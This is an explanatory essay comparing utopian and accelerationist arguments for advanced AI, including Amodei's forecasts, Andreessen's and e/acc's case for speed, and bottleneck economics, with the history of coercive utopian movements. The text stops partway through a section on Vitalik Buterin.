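# Utopian and accelerationist arguments for advanced AI, and the historical record of coercive utopian movements

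## What do "utopian", "accelerationist" and "coercive" mean in this debate?

The utopian argument for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that machines more capable than human experts could end most disease and poverty. The accelerationist argument is that developers should therefore build such machines as fast as they can. Critics respond that several twentieth-century movements that promised an ideal society forced people into it and killed a great many of them, and that advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. People who agree on most of the facts still misunderstand each other in this debate, in large part because of the vocabulary.

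Three statements illustrate the dispute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen demanded speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In 1957 the historian Jacob Talmon warned that when people each believe reason has shown them the one right society, they have "no arbiter except force" (quoted at length in Sargent, *In Defense of Utopia*, 2006).

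A person could accept all three. In his essay, Amodei describes AI's promise but also urges a slowdown so that work on the risks has time to catch up.

### Powerful AI, superintelligence and the state of AI now

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would think at 10 to 100 times human speed, use a computer as a remote worker does, and finish tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body, but it could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies could run at once, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

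Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Claims about one do not automatically apply to the other. Amodei's geniuses would still have to wait for cells to grow and for clinical trials to show whether patients improve, which is why he talks about years rather than days. He originally counted his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he counted from the present, which suggests he thinks powerful AI is close.

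As of December 2026, AI models match parts of the definition. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they produce most of the code at the major AI companies, when four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line. Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, Quartz (2026) reported, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers merged eight times as much code a day as two years before. More code does not necessarily mean an equal increase in work done, and in a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent put the gain in output at about four times. By January, models had also begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, as Amodei noted in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in September he described a further burst of progress since about the summer. Progress had begun to speed up well before then.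 On the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the best result rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

The bad outcome at the centre of the dispute is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would therefore count, even without extinction. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, but people use the term loosely. One person may mean extinction this century and another any permanent loss of human control at any date, so two people who both answer "10%" may still disagree substantially about the risk.

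### Three things people call utopia

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an invented island. Speakers now use it for a description of an ideal society, a plan to impose one, or a direction of improvement with no fixed end. *Rethinking utopia and utopianism* (Sargent, 2022) instead divides the field into literature, practice (including communes) and social theory. Those categories work well for classifying works, but for the argument about AI it seems more useful to ask what the speaker wants to do to other people.

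As a description, "utopia" in Sargent's definition means a non-existent society that an author describes in considerable detail, and a eutopia is one that the author means readers to find considerably better than their own. A eutopia does not have to be perfect, and it irritates Sargent when people write as if it did. More's islanders, for example, enslave people for leaving town without permission. By this standard, *Machines of Loving Grace* is more or less a eutopia. Amodei describes a world some years after powerful AI arrives, with most mental illness cured or far easier to treat and, in what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries growing by 20% a year. Calling the essay utopian in this sense is accurate but not very damaging. The criticism that matters would address whether the forecast is any good and whether people would like living in that world.

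A utopia becomes coercive when someone with power decides that people must live in it. Talmon and the philosopher Karl Popper had this in mind when they wrote about communism and fascism. Sargent accepts that they had a case but blames the insistence that one particular utopia is the only correct way to live. Faith and tradition can produce that insistence as easily as reason can. His example is the colonies of the Americas, where settlers pursued a better life and created a dystopia for the people already living there. Judging such a project requires looking at what happened to those people, not just at how the settlers described it.

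Amodei's position is mixed by that test. He worries about people who refuse the benefits of AI, as some now refuse vaccines, but he says that coercing them would be wrong and that he would try to persuade them. His plan for hostile governments, whether or not it is wise, relies on pressure backed by force. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, which he calls "the stick", share the benefits with countries that join, and isolate the rest until they are better off accepting the same bargain.

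The third use of the word doesn't involve a final ideal state. The technology writer Kevin Kelly prefers his own term, "protopia", for a world that gets perhaps one or two per cent better each year while every solution creates new problems. He keeps "utopia" for a future without problems, which he considers impossible and boring, and adds that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". Protopia is close to what Popper called piecemeal reform, which removes particular evils through small, reversible changes.

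Andreessen also denies being a utopian. He lists More's *Utopia* among his enemies and borrows the phrase "slouching toward Utopia" from the economist Brad DeLong. The denial is slightly surprising, because he wants a population of 50 billion or more and would like to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". But it is fair if "utopian" means imposing a finished design, because he offers none and wants to rely on markets instead. A critic who uses the word to mean only that he describes a wonderful world is also right, so the two don't really disagree yet.

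They could usefully argue about speed. Something that grows 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, while at Amodei's 20% it takes less than four. Kelly's method depends on people noticing the harms of each invention and finding remedies, and he thinks it will take decades to understand what today's language models are good and bad for. Someone can therefore support a direction of improvement but object to the pace because they think it leaves no time to correct mistakes.

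### Benefit, speed and overriding objectors

People often conflate three positions: that AI will bring great benefits, that developers should build it faster, and that the benefits justify overriding those who object. Each needs its own argument, and a person can believe in the benefits while rejecting the other two positions.

Amodei is a fair example, with the exception already noted for hostile governments. In November 2026 he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to secure the model and improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", and many speeds are possible between stopping and accelerating.

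Two people at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, have expressed similar views. Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher there, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, took this as a sign of agreement across the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei's September essay by agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). These statements are not a reliable guide to the actual pace of development. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast in November as it had a year earlier.

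Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development, in this debate the development of AI. Andreessen believes in AI's benefits and wants it developed faster, but he does not ask anyone to override objectors. He speaks of freeing people to make their own choices and says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But he also calls deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder". Most people think force is justified to stop a murder, so a reader who took the phrase literally could begin to argue for overriding objectors. His argument also leaves out that AI could end lives as well as save them, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time.

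A company that builds quickly exposes people to risks they never accepted, but a government that forbids it to build also overrides the company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes that regulation can "coerce unwilling actors", some of whom may turn out to be right that the danger is small. Even if everybody wanted a slowdown, they would still have to agree on who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it should not be Amodei, whose company was winning the race at the time.

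### A scale of coercion

Coercion means getting people to comply by force or the threat of force. It varies widely in severity. Expulsion from a group is at the mild end, forced labour and forced resettlement are worse, imprisonment is generally worse still, and killing is the most severe.

Expulsion barely counts as coercion. It is the usual sanction in what Sargent calls an intentional community, a group of at least five adults from more than one family who choose to live together for the sake of shared values. The threat is serious, because an expelled member may lose a home, a job and most of their friends. But they can live somewhere else, unlike someone in a labour camp, and the largest step on the scale of coercion is probably between people who can leave and people who can't.

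The ranking is rough. Ten years of forced labour is worse than a month in prison. Slavery, the punishment for unauthorised travel in More's *Utopia*, is easy to place, but it is harder to place the punishment in a 1579 dialogue, probably by Thomas Nicholas, in which a judge who takes a bribe has his leg sawn off with a wooden saw. Severity also does not measure how many people suffered, so scholars use a separate term, mass killing, for the intentional killing of many noncombatants. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino sets the threshold at 50,000 deaths within five years.

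On a strict reading, a fine for training an AI model without a licence is coercive, because every fine is ultimately backed by the threat of force. But it ranks below even expulsion on the scale. Anyone who calls both a licensing rule and a labour camp "coercive" is accurate, but should also say how far apart they are on that scale.

Ideological fanaticism is a state of mind that combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. It may or may not lead to coercion, since a fanatic may have no power over others. Coercion also doesn't require fanaticism, and an official may coerce thousands of people only to fill a quota.

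### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a builder plans to finish a couple's new kitchen by Christmas, and the couple want to know whether it will be done on time. They could study the plan, or ask about the last twenty kitchens the builder fitted and learn that twelve ran late. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases you compare a new case with. The share that ran late, 60%, is the base rate.

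The builder then objects that most of the late jobs involved moving walls. Only three of the ten simple refits ran late, so the base rate for those is 30%. Both figures are correct. The couple have to decide which kitchens theirs resembles, and they can't settle that by counting. The narrower class may be the better match, but it includes only ten kitchens, so one more late job would change the figure a lot.

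A utopian project is an organised attempt to remake a whole community or society to fit a picture of the ideal one. The strength of the historical warning about such projects may depend on which ones are counted together. Small communes and revolutionary governments may have very different rates of coercion, which a single combined rate would hide. An AI company might belong with either group, or with neither.

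The choice of definition can also distort the count of coercive utopian projects. If "utopian" means that somebody imposes the ideal by force, then every utopian project is coercive by definition, and the resulting base rate of 100% is not a historical finding. The definition therefore has to leave force out, so that we can use the historical record to find out how often utopian projects lead to it.

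## How is advanced AI supposed to make life much better?

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024, estimates how much good powerful AI could do, and how quickly. It assumes that such AI arrives and that nothing goes badly wrong, but doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is. Amodei calls the essay's contents guesses, but he gives reasons for them and enough numbers that a reader can check some of them.

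### When does being smarter help?

To judge what a "country of geniuses" could achieve, Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period. He borrows the concept from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low because hiring another one achieves very little. Amodei rejects both the view that AI would solve everything within days and the view that hardly anything would change because progress on most problems is limited by experiments or politics rather than by ideas.

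Several things can keep that return low. The outside world moves at its own speed, and experiments often have to be run one after another. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better computer can predict them only slightly further ahead. Human laws, habits and clinical trial rules add constraints, and so do the laws of physics, which cannot be broken.

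Amodei expects these obstacles to weaken over time, except for the physical laws. For example, an AI that can't speed up an animal experiment might invent a cell test that replaces it. The obstacles would therefore severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so later. He estimates how long this will take field by field, mostly by judgement.

### A century of medicine in a decade

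Amodei is most specific about biology, where he used to work. He imagines a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs lab robots or human assistants to run them, and invents new methods of measurement. This is his answer to the many biologists who think of AI as a way to analyse data and object that it can't improve bad data.

His central claim is that a tiny number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and thinks these discoveries together account for more than half of all progress. He argues that more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind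 CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, many teams could pursue them at once.

His main forecast is that AI will speed up biomedical progress tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to an even larger total but very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments have to be repeated in sequence, however clever the experimenter is.

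The CRISPR example is good, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s had plenty of other curiosities to investigate, including some, now forgotten, on which a brilliant person could have wasted 25 years.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, which look like the obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large trial can distinguish so small an effect from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, though they also had the advantage of a widespread disease, which let the trials gather cases quickly. Trials of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take years, unless researchers found an early sign of the disease that reliably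 predicted the outcome.

The results he expects include reliable prevention of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He supports the cancer forecast by noting that cancer death rates are already falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, so a 95% fall would require AI to do somewhat better than a century of ordinary progress.

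The forecast that people will live to 150 is weaker. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and suggests that a compressed century could double it again. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, many in childhood, and a second would require slowing ageing. He acknowledges this difference but trusts the trend anyway. He also points out that nobody could confirm the result within ten years, because no one alive today would have reached 150 by then.

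He applies the same multiplier to neuroscience and mental illness. One extra reason for hope is that researchers can experiment on artificial neural networks far more easily than on brains, and a mechanism they first found in AI systems later turned up in mice. He is less sure about conditions such as psychopathy that may involve brain structure.

### Poverty, peace and work

Amodei is less confident when people are the obstacle. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, since campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. Economic growth is harder, because intelligence can't overcome corruption and weak institutions as readily as it can solve problems in biology. He writes that his dream scenario of 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years.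 At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China was at roughly $13,000 when he wrote, so catching up would take about a decade, and longer if the population grows.

He is least confident about peace and governance, where he is unsure whether AI will help or harm. In medicine he is unsure only how much it will help and when. He sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI favours democracy in the way he thinks it favours health, and some reason to fear the opposite, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that AI could make courts more impartial and help people claim the public services they are owed, but says these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian".

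On work, he mainly admits he has no clear answer. While AI does 90% of a job, the person doing the other 10% becomes more productive and probably better paid. Eventually AI becomes so capable and cheap that this stops being true, and he thinks the economy will then need a new arrangement. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be a small part of it.

### Who would get the benefits?

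Other technology leaders make similar promises but assume different things about distribution. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He treats access to AI as the main thing to distribute. Such access would be very valuable, but a farmer with free expert advice from AI would still need fertiliser and a road to market.

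Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI should bring great prosperity and that sharing that prosperity fairly was more of a political question. This division of labour is reasonable if governments do share it fairly, but it also means the technology can fully succeed by his standard while many people gain little.

Elon Musk made the most far-reaching prediction at a Paris technology conference in May 2024, when he described a benign future in which probably nobody has a job and everyone has a "universal high income", with no shortage of goods or services. He assumed that abundance would settle how income is distributed, but someone would still own the robots, and people without wages would depend on the owners or the government for income.

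Amodei is more worried than these three. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched developed countries and did little for poor ones, and he expects a fair result only if companies and governments work for it.

### What would people do all day?

Amodei thinks that if the income does arrive, people will find meaning much as they do now, mostly in relationships and in difficult projects they care about. He enjoys getting faster at biking up a mountain, and it doesn't bother him that someone else is much better at it.

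The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the problem may extend beyond losing paid work. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", in which technology has matured and people have dealt with the dangers and the politics. In the shallow form of redundancy, people no longer need to work for pay, but they still have practical reasons to exercise, learn languages and bring up their children. In the deep form, they have almost no practical need to make an effort at anything. A drug would make them fit without exercise, a machine could put a language into their heads, and an AI might be a better parent than they are.

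Bostrom suggests that life could contain far more pleasure than it does now, and richer experiences, such as a deeper appreciation of beauty. People could pursue activities for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Other purposes might remain without being invented, because they depend on who acts. For example, nobody else can keep your promise for you, and a friend may want your company even if a substitute would be better.

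This seems a fairly good answer for people who are content with pursuits like golf. It's less reassuring for those who want to be needed, since the purposes that survive are mostly small and depend on other people continuing to care who does what. Bostrom leaves open how much of what people now value would remain. Deep redundancy is still a weak objection to curing childhood cancer, and Amodei's promises about disease don't depend on settling the question of purpose.

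### Why one slow step matters so much

Whether any of this happens quickly depends on the tasks that AI can't speed up. Suppose a research project needs nine years of reading, design and analysis, and one year of waiting for cells to grow. If AI did the nine years of work instantly, the project would still take a year. That is ten times faster, but further improvements in the AI's thinking wouldn't shorten it.

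The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer science. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If *p* is 90%, making that part ten times faster makes the whole only 5.3 times faster, and the whole can never become more than ten times faster, however fast that part gets.

There are two ways past the limit, and Amodei relies on both. One is to shorten the year of waiting, perhaps with better experiments. The other is to run more projects at once, so that each still takes a year but more of them finish. This requires more laboratories, which faster thinking doesn't provide.

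The same reasoning applies to whole economies, where the potential gain is larger. A tool that makes every worker 10% more productive raises incomes once, by about as much as five years of 2% growth. A tool that speeds up invention could raise the growth rate itself. Over 35 years, 2% growth doubles income, while 4% growth nearly quadruples it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes this possibility as the "invention of a method of invention". Faster invention would be welcome because economists have found signs that new ideas are getting harder to find.

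The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that tasks that are hard to automate could limit economic growth from AI. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still expensive, such as care from another person. The economy then grows at a rate closer to that of its slow-growing parts. But the tasks that hold back growth also keep human labour valuable. Without any such tasks, the economy would grow faster, but its gains would be harder to distribute.

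Growth models disagree mainly because they assume different amounts of automation. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade. But the inputs reflect what AI could do in about 2023, and the estimate leaves out any acceleration of science.

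At the other end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked in 2023 what would happen if AI could replace human workers across nearly the whole economy. Output could then buy more computers, which would run more AI workers, which would produce more output. They found it plausible that growth would become about ten times faster, but didn't think high confidence was warranted. Each result could be right under its own assumptions. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it is much closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's case for work done at a computer, and closer to the earlier case for work done by hand.

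Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and models how far AI could accelerate science. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, if every researcher adopted current AI, it could roughly double output in computing and statistics and multiply output in chemistry by 1.41. If AI did everything except physical work, the gain would be 15 to 16 times in fields such as mathematics but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

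That figure makes Amodei's tenfold forecast look demanding. By Amdahl's law, even if the other 60% of the work took no time, the physical 40% would have to become four times faster for the whole to become ten times faster. Amodei could reply that he is counting a few great discoveries rather than average output, but someone would still have to run the experiments behind those discoveries and then test the treatments.

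### What has AI delivered so far?

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for experiments on living cells. GeekRadar reported that in December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about whether a certain kind of space can take an unfamiliar form. The main result has a computer-checked proof. This is strong evidence for the first half of Amodei's argument, that machines can out-think experts, but much weaker evidence for the second half, that their thinking can produce cures.

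In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall found nothing in drug discovery like the acceleration in mathematics. Hall explains that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a predicted protein function, someone must make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated labs can so far handle only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

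AI-designed drugs have nevertheless reached patients. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. In the trial, 71 patients received either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on average in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Larger and longer trials are needed to establish whether the drug helps patients live longer.

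Driverless cars are the clearest case of a benefit AI already provides. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo's record shows that AI can prevent injuries, but its AI is specialised for driving, so the record is little evidence for or against the larger forecast about a "country of geniuses".

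Codreanu and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists from across the sciences and found that they save nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of that time back into research. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The researchers recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. This would inflate the hours saved more than it would explain the backlog.

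Amdahl's law predicts this pattern. The backlog grows because ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them. AI's longer list of ideas is still useful if someone can tell which are best, because scientists can test those first. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found connections between his calculations and fields as distant as ecology. Many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest until he brought in experts from those fields to steer the work.

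A randomized experiment gives better evidence than a survey about what AI causes. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had adopted such agents on their own did produce more work than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

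Six months is short for social science, where a single paper can take years, so the extra projects may still turn into papers. These researchers mostly don't need a laboratory, so if the papers never appear, the obstacle will be something other than slow lab work, perhaps researchers' limited time or the judgement needed to finish a project.

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), found that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so some enthusiasm was likely. Reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific use of ChatGPT. This help is useful, but it is a modest part of what Amodei's virtual biologist would do.

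### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but object that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through decades of reorganisation.

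Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. AI executives who promise a compressed century, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks. People who defend existing institutions against AI do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to do both. They treat the objection that clinical trials will delay AI's cures as a place to start work, asking whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could organise approval differently. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

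The chart is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay is linked as an example of the first group. He lists human constraints among his limiting factors and discusses clinical trials at some length. He also cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. The disagreement is about how hard the bottlenecks are to overcome.

Optimists reasonably reply that AI could also work on removing bottlenecks, and could put more thought into it than people have ever put into anything. Some of them think Amodei is too cautious for this reason. They see no reason for AI to stop improving at the level of the best humans, and they expect robots to speed up physical work as well. Amodei adds that medicine is unusual because effective treatments generally reach patients once someone has developed them.

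The reply addresses slow experiments better than slow institutions. Better robots can run more experiments by themselves, but a better plan for approving drugs has no effect until a legislature or regulator adopts it. Those bodies may have good reasons to hesitate, such as a past drug that looked safe and wasn't. AI could write the plan and argue for it, but it would have to wait for the people who decide to agree, unless it overrode them. Kapoor and colleagues would start on those reforms now, and an optimist who wants the cures within ten years has good reason to help them.

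## Why do accelerationists want AI built faster?

Accelerationists are less willing to wait for advanced AI than some others who also expect it to cure most diseases. Some accelerationists worry about patients who would die in the meantime, others worry about China or regulators, and a few believe the laws of physics support their position. Their practical arguments are stronger than their philosophical ones, but the philosophy came first and explains some of the movement's confidence.

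### From Nick Land to e/acc

The British philosopher Nick Land, who began writing about acceleration in the 1990s, treats capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself. Trade pays for machines, the machines produce more to trade, and each round makes the next one faster. This is the opposite of the negative feedback in a thermostat, which switches the heating off when a room gets too warm. In Land's account, nobody steers the loop, it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and people are useful to it only for a while.

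Karl Marx had already linked speeding up capitalism to ending it, saying in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* (2013) revived accelerationism on the left. They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions, so it produces slightly better gadgets when it could be shortening the working week. They wanted to keep its technology and repurpose it under economic planning. They also denied being techno-utopians, because they thought technology was never enough without political action.

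Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), has almost the opposite politics. Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied by asking what it was. His movement kept Land's idea of a self-driving loop, dropped the planning, and was much more optimistic about where the loop would lead.

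### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out the movement's founding argument in point form. Tidied up, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
2. Living things are good at this, intelligence makes them better at it, and a market economy is itself a form of intelligence.
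3. So physics favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. Central control gets in the way, because planners understand too little and suppress the variety that adaptation needs.
5. Therefore people should speed the process up and let markets steer it.

The first four steps describe how the world works, but the fifth is a claim about what people should do. To reach it, Verdon needs the further premise that whatever physics favours is good. The closest he comes to one is an appeal to the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus could nourish younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, that doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

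Verdon could repair the argument by adding a value that many people share, such as that more conscious life is better than less. But then the argument depends on whether building AI quickly would produce more conscious life or end it, which we can't learn from thermodynamics. If the risk of ending it is high, someone who cares about conscious life has a good reason to go slowly.

The physics is also shakier than it looks. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the movement's core as a supposed principle that favours ever more complex and productive life. Verdon derives his version from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it states that

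P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

where Δ*S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is a physical constant. A dropped egg produces a lot of entropy when it smashes, so smashing is enormously more likely than unsmashing. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse. It doesn't predict whether anyone will drop the egg, and it certainly doesn't predict that eggs will develop into stock markets.

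*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) also starts from thermodynamics, but concludes that the accelerationist path is fragile. A civilisation running close to its physical limits would have set its safety margins based on past shocks, and could fail when a new kind of shock came. The paper also argues that stagnation would be fatal. If thermodynamics can support such different advice, the advice probably depends mostly on other assumptions.

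Step four is more persuasive. Verdon cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. This is a fair analogy for why many competing firms may do better than one ministry. But variety helps a population because the failures die out while the others carry on. Start-ups can fail this way, but an AI system that escaped human control might destroy the successful experiments too.

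### Growth, markets and planners

Andreessen names both Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints", but his argument doesn't depend on the physics. It starts from growth, which he considers the source of everything good. He says growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. In his view, anyone who slows technology therefore threatens everything else people value.

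He is right that growth has paid for a great deal, but it also depends on things he treats as its results, such as peace and honest courts. Long-run growth needs technology, but not every technology. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but it also poisoned children, and economies kept growing after governments banned it.

Andreessen's case against planners comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about their own work and wants. Prices gather that knowledge in a way that a central office can't. This is a powerful argument against a ministry that sets the output of every factory, but a weaker one against a single prohibition. To ban lead in petrol, a government only has to know that lead is poisonous.

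Markets also correct some mistakes better than others. Andreessen points out that a seller who loses buyers has to improve or leave, but the people a product harms are often not the people who buy it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Nordhaus was estimating how innovators and everyone else divide the gains. Any serious harm a powerful AI system might do to bystanders has to be subtracted from those gains first.

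### Is the manifesto utopian?

Under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", Andreessen adopts what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which holds that human nature is flawed and won't change much, and that societies must settle for trade-offs. People with the opposing, unconstrained vision believe that enough knowledge and good intentions can produce real solutions. Andreessen associates this view with communism and rule by experts. He says he prefers to take people as they are, test ideas against experience and make changes at the margin.

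Some sympathetic readers believe Andreessen's denial that he is a utopian. The CGO's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* accepts his appeals to Sowell and Hayek, but adds that he invited suspicion by quoting the Futurist Manifesto of 1909, whose author, Filippo Marinetti, later became a fascist. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) finds the denial implausible because Andreessen wants to drive as many prices as possible to zero.

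Andreessen's promises fit badly with Sowell's constrained vision, which is about trade-offs, because they leave very few. He thinks more technology can solve any material problem. He wants to raise everyone on Earth to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand, and he expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He sees no conflict between profits and welfare, or between growth and the environment. He also writes about becoming "technological supermen", which he describes partly in terms of technical education and working well in teams.

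He also contradicts himself about scarcity. He promises to make everything people want abundant, but he argues that there will always be jobs because human wants are infinite, which would mean that something will always be scarce.

Andreessen thinks there are firm limits on what governments can achieve, but he sees few limits on what technology can. He denies being a utopian, which is fair as a description of his methods, but his promises are utopian.

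### Lost lives and inevitable progress

The simplest argument for speed is that people die when technology is delayed. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues this more carefully than Andreessen does. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) includes a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but the overall rise is far larger. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful.

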